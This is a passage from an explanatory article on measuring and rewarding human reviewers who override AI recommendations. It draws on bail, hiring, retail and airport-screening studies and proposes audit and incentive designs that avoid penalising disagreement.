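The damage can last if developers retrain the model on final decisions and treat every agreement as correct. If reviewers catch 30 of the 100 errors, the other 70 enter the training data as right answers. The new model may learn to repeat them, and reviewers who are still afraid to disagree will accept them again. Their agreement will look like further evidence that the model is right.

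If the lender knows the catch rate, meaning the share of the model's errors that staff override, it can calculate the model's true error rate. For example, if overrides reveal errors in 3 percent of recommendations and the catch rate is 30 percent, the true error rate is 10 percent. But to estimate the catch rate, the lender needs second reviews of agreements as well as overrides. Until it removes the penalty for overriding, it should respond to an unexplained fall in overrides by reviewing more agreements.

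## What overrides reveal about reviewers

An employer that logs every case can easily calculate each reviewer's override rate, but that rate is a poor guide to her skill because it also depends on which cases she gets, how cautious she is and how often the model is wrong. To judge her overrides, the employer has to compare her results with what the model would have achieved on similar cases, or test her on cases with a known answer. Even then, it will rarely have enough cases to rank reviewers.

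### Why equally good reviewers have different override rates

Suppose two equally skilled loan officers each override 80 percent of the wrong recommendations they see and 2 percent of the right ones. One handles salaried applicants, for whom the model is wrong in 2 percent of cases, so she overrides 3.6 percent of recommendations. The other handles self-employed applicants, for whom the model is wrong in 12 percent of cases, so she overrides 11.4 percent. A manager who compares the two rates might think the second officer distrusts the model, but her rate is higher only because the model makes more mistakes on her files.

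A reviewer's caution also affects how often she overrides the model. Suppose the model recommends refusing anyone whose risk of default is above 20 percent, and two loan officers estimate every risk exactly as the model does. One also refuses anyone above 20 percent, so she never overrides it. The other accepts risks of up to 30 percent, so she overrides every refusal between 20 and 30 percent. The two judge risk equally well, and if the lender thinks the second takes too much risk, it can give her a lower limit.

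Very low override rates are especially hard to interpret. If a model is wrong once in 200 cases, a perfect reviewer who handles 400 cases a month will override two on average, and in about one month in seven she will have nothing to override. In those months, her override rate will be the same as that of a colleague who accepts everything without opening a file. A rate near zero can mean that the model is excellent, that nobody is reviewing its recommendations, or that reviewers are afraid to disagree.

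### Sixty-two bail judges and one algorithm

The 2023 bail study by Angelova and colleagues separates judges' skill from both case mix and caution. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on new-arrest risk, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations, or 18 percent overall.

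The comparison relies on judges seeing similar defendants. The court ran around the clock with judges on rotating shifts. When the economists compared cases from the same kind of shift, they found no sign that some judges received riskier defendants than others.

Comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate separates skill from caution. A judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants and agrees with the algorithm's ranking would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores, so her results would match the algorithm's. If the people she releases miss court or get arrested again more often than those 80 would, she must have picked worse.

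Because these outcomes can be observed only for defendants who are released, the economists extended the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would then miss court or get arrested again, compared with 13.8 percent of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

Misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The economists estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did no better than picking people at random.

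A judge who chose at random whom to release would expect a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, however many people she released. The average rate among defendants the judges actually released was 15.9 percent. This comparison covers all of a judge's decisions, including the large majority in which she followed the algorithm, so for many judges the overrides seem to have cancelled out any benefit from the advice.

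The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. The 14.7 percent figure has a margin of error of about two points, and the 95 percent interval for the share of judges who did no better than random is about 41 to 97 percent. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. The interval for that share is about 78 to 100 percent, so it is possible that hardly any judges did better than the algorithm.

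Still, luck did not explain all the differences between judges. The economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who appeared one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

### Skilled judges did not override less

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what the better ones did differently. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm in the "high-skill" group and 3.5 points higher in the "low-skill" group. Yet both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and released almost the same share of defendants at every risk score, so a court could have learned almost nothing from override rates about which judges were good at overriding.

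The high-skill group includes any judge with more than a 10 percent chance of having outperformed the algorithm, so some judges in it may have done worse than the algorithm. But the economists also found no clear link between performance and override rates when they measured performance on a continuous scale instead of dividing judges into two groups.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports included warnings from court staff, which did predict misconduct. They also seemed to react more to dramatic events. After police arrested another defendant on pretrial release for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage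 points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The economists call this evidence suggestive, and the difference between the two reactions is only marginally statistically significant.

The study found no clear link between judges' skill and their experience, gender, race, party, law degree or time as a prosecutor, so a court could not easily use these to identify good judges. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. But testing eight unrelated characteristics gives about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so this is a weak reason to distrust former officers.

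All of these results assume that the trend across judges holds for the people they detained, and that every judge aims only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes. A judge who knowingly accepted a little more risk to release a single parent would look unskilled. But the law in that city forbids such considerations, and the results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants. In every group the economists checked, at least 74 percent of judges underperformed. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Because the judges always saw the algorithm's advice, the study cannot show how they would have done without it.

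Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent in the abstract of a later version, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published online in 2025.

### A county where the tool did worse

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of the cases where the judge had not seen it and in about 24 percent of those where the judge had.

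Seeing the tool's recommendation did not change how often the judge made mistakes, either by setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well or by releasing someone who didn't. Following the tool in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, whether the researchers counted missed court dates or new violent crimes. The tool tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended.

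The two studies can be reconciled. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent when deciding without the tool. Because most defendants don't commit a violent crime on release, a stricter rule will nearly always produce more unnecessary cash bail. The judge may have beaten the tool mainly because the tool's cut-off was too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate.

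An override can therefore improve a decision even if the reviewer is no better than the model at judging risk. If most of a reviewer's good overrides are of this kind, her employer could get the same benefit on every case by moving the cut-off.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in criminal courts and found mixed results in comparisons of judges and algorithms. Judges often override algorithms, but the review found little evidence on when this helps. It would be unwise to assume that 90 percent of judges elsewhere, let alone of nurses or loan officers, would do better to follow their model.

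### Hiring managers who overrode a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that managers who more often overrode a hiring test's recommendations got worse results. The study covered 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The data include 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the firms introduced the test.

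The economists judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Keeping people longer was valuable to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training. The test seems to have helped, since people hired after firms introduced it stayed about 25 percent longer.

The economists counted every pair in which a manager hired someone with a worse rating and passed over someone with a better one, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs. A simple count of overrides would have been unfair to managers with few green applicants. Suppose two applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs. Hiring both yellows makes four such pairs, the most possible. Hiring one of each makes one, so the manager's "exception rate" is 25 percent. The average rate across real groups of applicants was 22 percent.

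At the same location and with similar applicants, managers whose rate of exceptions to the test's recommendations was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, hired people whose job tenures were 6 to 7 percent shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they noticed something good about an applicant, their hires should have stayed longer.

A manager might have had a good reason that the ratings didn't capture, such as an unusually weak group of greens. Hoffman and colleagues checked by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. Greens passed over for a yellow later stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow, though this difference could be due to chance. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 14 and 12 percent longer than the red. They also had output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign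 that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow, she appears to have overridden the test even though she followed it. The result held in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, but some false exceptions probably remain. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who hires for her own team, or for more complex work, may have better reasons to disagree with a test.

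The override rate may have predicted results in the hiring study but not among the bail judges because the hiring study had far more people to compare, or because the managers who overrode most were overconfident. But the 6 to 7 percent is an average across hundreds of managers. A manager with a high exception rate might still know something useful, so the rate is a reason to look at how her hires turned out before drawing any conclusion about her.

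### A retailer that ignored some overrides at random

Courts and recruiters never see what would have happened to the same person under the opposite decision. A retail chain can get much closer to seeing this, because it sells the same product in many places. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha used this advantage in an experiment with an American car parts retailer, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020).

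The retailer's tool forecast sales and recommended removing slow-selling parts from particular stores. The merchants, who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others that it picked at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The experiment involved more than 30,000 products.

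Overall, the overrides reduced profits by 5.77 percent. But for new parts whose sales were still growing, they raised profits by more than 23 percent. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were established or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

The researchers think the merchants' contacts helped them know more about new parts, which have no sales history for the tool to learn from. Owners usually have cars under warranty repaired at dealerships, which buy parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers can tell early which parts sell. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants often heard about this from their suppliers. The explanation fits the results well, but the experiment did not test it directly.

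If the retailer had seen only the 5.77 percent, it might have stopped all overrides and lost the benefit on new products. Instead, it could let merchants override the tool on new products and have them follow it on the rest. An employer should look for similar differences before judging a reviewer's overrides bad, since a loan officer may be excellent with new businesses and poor with established ones.

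The experiment tested only overrides in which the tool recommended removing a part and a merchant wanted to keep it, so it does not show how well merchants spot parts that the tool wrongly keeps. Few employers could copy the design, because it means deliberately ignoring a reviewer who may be right. That could leave a retailer with an unsold brake pad, but in a hospital it could harm a patient.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

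Where experiments on real cases are too risky, an employer can seed the queue with cases whose right answer is known. A lender might take an old application whose facts it has thoroughly checked, change the name and attach a wrong recommendation. The lender should also include some cases with correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

The system has to stop each seeded case before the decision takes effect, so that a made-up applicant doesn't receive a loan. A hospital should never attach a wrong recommendation to a patient who is waiting for treatment, but it could add an old scan under an invented name. Reviewing seeded cases takes time away from real ones, so the employer should count this work as part of the workload.

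Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well this works. It analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The officers were looking for threats themselves, not checking an AI's recommendation, but measuring their performance raises much the same problems.

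Officers' scores on the projected images predicted whether they would find real prohibited items. The researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get such items past the checkpoint. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

#### Realism

Officers found a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a score of 90 percent does not mean an officer would find 90 percent of real weapons. One likely reason is that some images are easy to recognise as fakes. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers thought about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic.

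Seeded recommendations could have the same problem. If a lender creates wrong recommendations by turning approvals into refusals at random, many will be absurd, and officers will catch them easily. The model's real mistakes are more likely to be plausible, such as counting the same debt twice. An employer can make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes that second reviews have found, but these will leave out any kind of mistake that second reviewers miss.

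Seeding also means that reviewers see wrong recommendations more often. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which is one reason airports add fake threats to baggage scans. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the employer adds one seeded error to every 50 cases, reviewers will see errors about 20 times as often. This may help keep them alert, but their catch rate during the tests will probably be higher than it was without them.

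#### Telling staff about the tests

The officers at this airport knew the system was testing them. Knowing this may make people more careful, but as long as they can't tell which cases are tests, they have to be careful with all of them. An employer that keeps the programme secret gets a better picture of ordinary behaviour at first. But staff are likely to find out, and they may then see each seeded case as a trap. For regular monitoring, it makes more sense to tell reviewers that seeded cases exist, roughly how common they are and what the employer does with the results, but not which cases they are.

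#### Learning to recognise the tests

Average scores at the airport rose over the four years. The officers may have become better at their jobs, or they may have got used to the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10 percent of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

Office staff might recognise seeded cases because the addresses don't exist or because a colleague has already mentioned the same strange file. An employer can check for this by comparing catch rates on new and old seeded cases. It can also compare the catch rate on seeded cases with the rate that second reviews suggest for real ones. If reviewers catch 90 percent of seeded errors but only 50 percent of real ones, the seeded cases are too easy or too familiar.

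The airport data also lacked usable figures on false alarms, so an officer could have improved her score by stopping more bags without the researchers knowing.

### How many cases it takes to judge one person

An officer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 percent. A colleague who catches 13 of 20 has a rate of 65 percent, with an interval of about 43 to 82 percent. The first officer may well be better, but a difference of three cases could easily be luck.

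Ranking a whole team makes the problem worse, because somebody has to come last. Suppose 30 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80 percent and each sees 20 seeded errors. By chance, about two will catch 19 or 20, and about one will catch 12 or fewer. A manager reading the list would seem to have two excellent reviewers and one who misses at least 40 percent of errors, although all 30 are equally good.

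More tests help, but slowly:

| Seeded errors | Errors caught | 95 percent interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, including one seeded error, would need about a working year to see 250 seeded errors. By then she may have improved, and the employer may have replaced the model.

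Buser and colleagues studied the same problem using reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Averaged over the airport's eight half-year periods, officers each needed to see 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The average officer saw about 345 in six months. The number of images needed increased as scores rose and officers became harder to tell apart. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images per officer, and no officer saw that many.

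The researchers found that a standard formula predicted these changes well. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, 20 cases give about 0.32, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in reviewers' scores would be noise. Suppose the team's average catch rate is 80 percent and one reviewer scores 60 percent on 20 cases. The best estimate of her true catch rate is about 74 percent, which is below the average by 32 percent of the 20-point gap. This assumes that reviewers differ from one another about as much as the airport officers did.

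Ordinary outcomes have the same limits. Even with an average of about 610 cases per bail judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A judge with that many cases would release about 500 people. If 16 percent of them miss court or get arrested again, the margin of error is more than three percentage points, larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm.

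Small tests are much more useful for judging a group. If those 30 reviewers together catch 480 of 600 seeded errors, the employer can be fairly confident that the team's catch rate on such cases is between about 77 and 83 percent. It could then test whether a new screen layout or a smaller caseload changes that rate. Goulas and colleagues gave each Greek teacher only one wrong mark to check, which was enough to compare groups of teachers but not to judge any one of them.

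A small test can also pick out someone whose results are extreme. If the team catches 80 percent of seeded errors and one reviewer catches only 4 of 20, bad luck can't plausibly explain the gap. Her manager should first check whether she got harder cases than her colleagues or had less time to read them.

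## Incentives that do not punish disagreement

An employer that applies the same sanction to every mistake it finds can still punish disagreement if it looks for mistakes mainly among overrides. Suppose a lender audits every override but only 2 percent of agreements, and imposes a sanction F whenever an auditor finds an error. A loan officer is 70 percent sure that the AI is wrong about an applicant. If she overrides it, she has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and is certain to be audited, so her expected sanction is 0.30F. If she agrees, she has a 70 percent chance of being wrong but only a 2 percent chance of being audited, so her expected sanction is 0.70 × 0.02 × F, or 0.014F.

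Overriding is better for the lender but about 21 times as risky for the officer. If she cared only about avoiding the sanction, she would override only when she was more than 98 percent sure. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) identifies audits after bad outcomes as one of the main reasons to expect an override penalty.

### Auditing agreements as often as overrides

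Auditing overrides and agreements at the same rate reverses the order. If the lender audits a share *s* of each, the officer's expected sanction is 0.30*s*F for overriding and 0.70*s*F for agreeing, so the better decision is also safer for her.

Auditing overrides and agreements at the same rate doesn't require more audits. Suppose officers make 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are overrides, and the lender currently audits all 100 overrides and 18 of the 900 agreements. If it instead picks 118 of the 1,000 decisions at random, it will audit about 12 overrides and 106 agreements.

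Twelve overrides may be too few to reveal a fault in the model, so the lender might want to keep auditing a larger share of overrides than of agreements. It can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each error by the inverse of its sampling rate. The lender audits one agreement in 50, so an error in an agreement counts 50 times, while an error in an override counts once. The officer's expected score is then 0.70 × 0.02 × 50, or 0.70, if she agrees, and 0.30 if she overrides.

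Weighted scores are right on average but can be far off for any one person. Suppose an officer accepts 900 recommendations, of which 18 are wrong, and the lender audits 18 of the 900. About 70 percent of the time, the lender will find none of her errors and score her at zero. If it finds one, it will score her at 50, because each audited case represents 50, and that is nearly three times the true number. The lender should use weighted scores to judge teams, and an equal random sample for anything that affects one person's pay or job. It can still audit extra overrides to look for faults in the model, as long as it doesn't use the results in appraisals.

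### What should count as a mistake

Suppose a loan officer approves 50 applicants whom the model would have refused, each with a true default risk of 20 percent. If approving someone who defaults is as bad as refusing someone who would repay, all 50 approvals are right, because each applicant is more likely to repay than default. But about ten will still default, and a manager who judges the officer by outcomes will count those approvals as mistakes.

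An auditor should instead judge whether the loan officer's reasoning was sound given what she knew at the time. Evaluators of American judges are supposed to do this by assessing the reasoning in written opinions and ignoring how the cases turned out. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that knowing the outcome may still affect how evaluators see the reasoning, so it is safer not to tell the auditor whether the borrower repaid.

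These audits take longer than checking repayment records, and they favour people who write well. An officer could have a convincing explanation for every approval and still lose money on most of them. The lender should therefore keep comparing outcomes across hundreds of loans, even if it doesn't judge individual decisions by whether the loan defaulted.

Under symmetric scoring, an error counts the same whether the reviewer made it by agreeing with the model or by overriding it. Her score is the number of wrong recommendations she accepted plus the number of right ones she overrode. If a wrong approval does four times as much harm as a wrong refusal, it counts four times as much, whether she or the model proposed it. A reviewer who wants a low score then has reason to override when her employer would want her to.

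The main cost is paying for second reviews to find the errors missed in cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Under symmetric scoring, reviewers can also take the blame for errors that nobody could have noticed. An employer can avoid this by counting a missed error only if a second reviewer could find it in the same file.

The score should not include a target for the override rate. An adherence target discourages good overrides, and a minimum override rate can force reviewers to make bad ones. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and a perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 20. If her employer requires an override rate of at least 5 percent, she has to override 30 correct recommendations as well. That leaves 30 errors, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the cases. Managers can still watch the override rate for sudden changes.

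### Does paying for accuracy work?

The simplest symmetric incentive is to pay people for being right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Each participant was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, whether or not they had followed the AI.

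Payment made people slightly less reliant on the AI. In one experiment with 812 people, those who could consult the AI did so on an average of 5.4 of the six questions without payment and 4.9 with payment. Their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 percent with payment, but people who had the same payment and no AI got 33 percent right. Gains were similar in two further experiments, from 11 to 16 percent and from 7 to 14 percent. Even when a wrong answer cost them money, people who could consult the AI said they didn't know only 2 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 41 percent for people without it.

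Because the advice was almost always bad, these experiments cannot show whether payment also makes people reject good advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024), almost 1,500 participants estimated prices with the help of an algorithm, a task where the usual worry is that people ignore useful advice. Participants whose pay depended on performance relied on the algorithm more than those on fixed pay. Payment may make people more careful about when to follow advice, which would explain both results, but the tasks were so different that this is only a plausible guess.

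Paying people for accuracy does not always help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts in AI-written text with help from another AI. A bonus for accuracy did not make them more accurate overall or less likely to rely too much on the AI's help, though it helped on harder cases.

Paying people to work independently can backfire. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or choose one themselves. The first group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they chose the label themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for choosing correctly, only on images where the AI had low confidence.

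Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's label outright, from about 50 percent of the time with no bonus to 13 percent with the flat bonus and 20 percent with the targeted one. But many people with the flat bonus only pretended to work independently. That group clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer in about 45 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent in the group without a bonus.

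Accuracy was 64.3 percent with no bonus, 63.2 with the flat bonus and 65.3 with the targeted one. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from about 50 to 57 percent. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but they are small compared with the variation between people. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary significance test would not rule out chance. The evidence that people game a flat bonus is much stronger than the evidence that a targeted bonus improves decisions.

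Many experiments on human-AI decisions may also have little relevance to workplaces because participants have almost nothing to lose. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies that used online workers. Of the 88 that described how they paid people, 41 mentioned only a flat payment, the same for right and wrong answers.

### Accountability without money

People may also check the machine more carefully when they have to answer for a decision. Skitka's *Automation* describes a simulated flight task in which students who were not held accountable followed a moving target, watched gauges and received instructions from an automated aid. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Yet they followed the aid's instructions in an average of 3.92 out of six cases where the other instruments contradicted it.

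Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), also with students and simulated flights. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding students accountable for narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not bring the same benefit. An employer that holds reviewers accountable mainly for speed should not expect them to check recommendations more carefully.

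The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. But conscientious pilots are probably more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so this pattern doesn't show that an employer can reduce errors by making people feel accountable.

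*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment with a more encouraging result. Fifty-two students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Accountability removed the extra errors that students made with the less reliable aid.

Overall, accountability for accuracy seems to help somewhat, at least among students. None of these experiments tested people who, like many reviewers, had to answer only for their disagreements.

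### Reasons and time

If only overrides require a written reason, reviewers can avoid the work by agreeing. An employer can remove this incentive by asking for reasons equally often for agreements and overrides. In the penalty model, the fixed penalty *k* then applies to both choices and cancels out.

Asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their decisions, instead of every override, need not take more time. If reviewers override ten of every 100 recommendations and spend ten minutes explaining each override, they spend 100 minutes on explanations. If the software instead picked 20 of the 100 cases at random before reviewers decided them, and each explanation took five minutes, the total would be the same. The employer would receive reasons for only about two of the ten overrides, so it would learn less about the model's faults. It could recover some of this information by having reviewers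 add any new fact, such as a duplicate debt, to the case file whenever they find one.

Asking for reasons does not guarantee that people think. Doctors often pick a meaningless reason to get past an alert, and reviewers could paste "consistent with file" under every agreement. It is more useful to ask what evidence would have changed the decision, because that is harder to answer without opening the file. Someone still has to read the answers, or reviewers will soon learn that their answers don't matter.

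Time credit accounts for the extra minutes a difficult case takes. If an employer allows 15 minutes for a contested call instead of holding every reviewer to an eight-minute average, reviewers can override as often as they need to without missing the target. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) similarly argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that overriding should not harm the career of someone whose employer measures throughput.

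People should also check AI recommendations more often when checking takes less effort. In Holstein and colleagues' mathematical model, working out her own answer is worthwhile for a person only if she is sufficiently more accurate than the AI, and halving the effort halves the accuracy advantage she needs.

The credit must not depend on the final decision, or reviewers could earn extra time by overriding. Someone who spends 15 minutes on a doubtful case and then agrees with the AI has done as much work as someone who overrides it. But if reviewers can claim the credit for any case, they may claim it for easy ones, as people did with the flat bonus. The employer could limit it to cases where the model has low confidence or where the reviewer's first judgement differed from the recommendation. It would also have to accept lower output, since people with the targeted bonus got through about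 7 percent fewer images than those without one.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers find it hard to judge a case independently once they have seen a recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses evidence that wrong recommendations anchor clinicians' judgements and make radiologists less accurate. Advice can also affect people who haven't asked for it. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically, the share of unpaid participants who declined to answer fell from 35 to 1 percent. The result was similar when participants could choose whether to consult the AI.

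Employers can measure this influence by having staff record a provisional judgement before they see the recommendation. Suppose a loan officer does this for 200 loans, then sees the recommendations and makes her final decisions. On second review, 160 of her first judgements and 170 of her final decisions prove right. She corrected 18 mistakes after seeing the recommendations, but she also abandoned eight correct judgements, which the lender could not have known from her final decisions alone.

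The employer should not treat a reviewer's change of mind as a fault in itself, since the AI's recommendation is meant to change some minds. If managers criticise reviewers for inconsistency, they will learn to defend their first answer or to leave it vague.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people whose first judgement was wrong usually stuck to it even when the AI was right. Judging first may therefore prevent some careless agreement but also lead to more harmful overrides. An employer might try this on a random tenth of cases and check whether final decisions improve.

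### Withholding some recommendations

If an AI makes no recommendation, a reviewer cannot be penalized for rejecting one. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an employer can sometimes get better decisions by withholding the AI's least certain recommendations.

In their example where the reviewer and the machine each hold one piece of information, a penalty of 2 raised the error rate from 12.5 to about 14 percent. If the AI's output is "don't know" in the middle third of cases, the same set-up implies error rates of 8.3 percent without the penalty and 9.0 percent with it. Most of this improvement would occur even without the penalty, because a reviewer who sees "don't know" learns that the machine's information is neither very good nor very bad, which she could not have learned from a yes or no.

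Withholding a risk score is different, because it only removes information. In a second example, the machine's scores range from 25 to 75 percent and the outcome is partly random, so even a reviewer who uses all information perfectly is wrong in 33.3 percent of cases. With the penalty of 2, the formulas imply an error rate of 35.4 percent. If the employer hides every score between about 40 and 60 percent, the rate falls to 34.0 percent. Hiding those scores from a reviewer who faces no penalty would raise her error rate from 33.3 to 33.6 percent.

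Withholding scores is therefore a second-best remedy for employers that cannot remove the penalty, for example because it comes from juries or newspapers. It requires a model that can identify the cases where it is uncertain, and reviewers with enough time to decide those cases alone. It may also fail if people treat a missing score as a warning. A judge who believes that the tool withholds scores for dangerous defendants could still expect blame for releasing a defendant without a score. McLaughlin and Spiess did not test these theoretical results on real reviewers.

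### How aviation separates safety data from discipline

Pilots, like reviewers, know about mistakes that their superiors won't discover unless someone reports them. In the United States, pilots can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend their licences. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

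Sending a report can also protect a pilot if the FAA finds out about a violation some other way. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, she can avoid a fine or suspension if she reported the violation within ten days and it was not deliberate. The FAA can still put the violation on her record. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of qualification or competence, and she cannot use it if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years.

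The American reporting system protects pilots from the regulator but not from their airline. In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 also restricts what employers may do with reports, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

Only part of this approach applies to overrides. Aviation regulators offer protection to get information they would not otherwise have, but an employer's log already records every override and who made it, so the employer gains nothing by promising immunity in exchange for that record. Protection is useful when a reviewer reports that she accepted a recommendation and later realised it was wrong, because the log does not mark that case as an error. A hospital could promise not to discipline anyone who reports such a mistake within ten days, unless they deliberately caused harm or falsified records.

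The separation of roles is also worth copying. A quality team could hold the named records and give managers results for whole teams. The quality team would share a reviewer's individual results only under published conditions, such as evidence that she closed files without opening them, or an error rate that was clearly too high on a large enough sample. But a quality team on the employer's payroll is less independent than NASA, and in an office with four reviewers, everyone will guess whose results are whose. Total secrecy would go too far, because a reviewer cannot learn from her bad overrides if nobody may tell her about them.

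### What to do about harmful overrides

The strongest objection to protecting overrides is that many of them do harm. Most bail judges in one large study did worse than the algorithm, and an employer that removes every deterrent may get more harmful overrides. Patients and borrowers also have a right to good decisions, whatever the reviewer thinks of the model.

The objection is a good reason to correct bad overrides, but it doesn't justify penalizing all overrides, which would stop good ones too. An employer that has measured a reviewer's errors can instead coach her, ask for a second opinion or narrow her authority.

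Take the loan officer who reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. She overrides 39 because she sees a duplicate debt, and is right about 30 of them. She overrides another 120 because of a vague unease, and is right about only 30. Assume that no file falls into both groups. Also suppose that a colleague who judges the uneasy cases afresh would support the override in 80 percent of those where the model is wrong and 20 percent of those where it is right. The lender could expect these results:

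| Policy | Wrong decisions | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her overrides alone | 139 | 0 |
| Remove her power to override | 100 | 0 |
| Coach her to stop overriding on unease alone | 79 | 0 |
| Allow overrides only for a fact she can document | 79 | 0 |
| Get a second opinion on the 120 uneasy cases | 73 | 120 |

Removing her power to override would reduce her total errors, but it would also prevent the 30 corrections she makes by noticing duplicate debts. A manager who looked only at the total might think the policy had worked. The other policies do better because they target only the overrides that go wrong.

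#### Coaching

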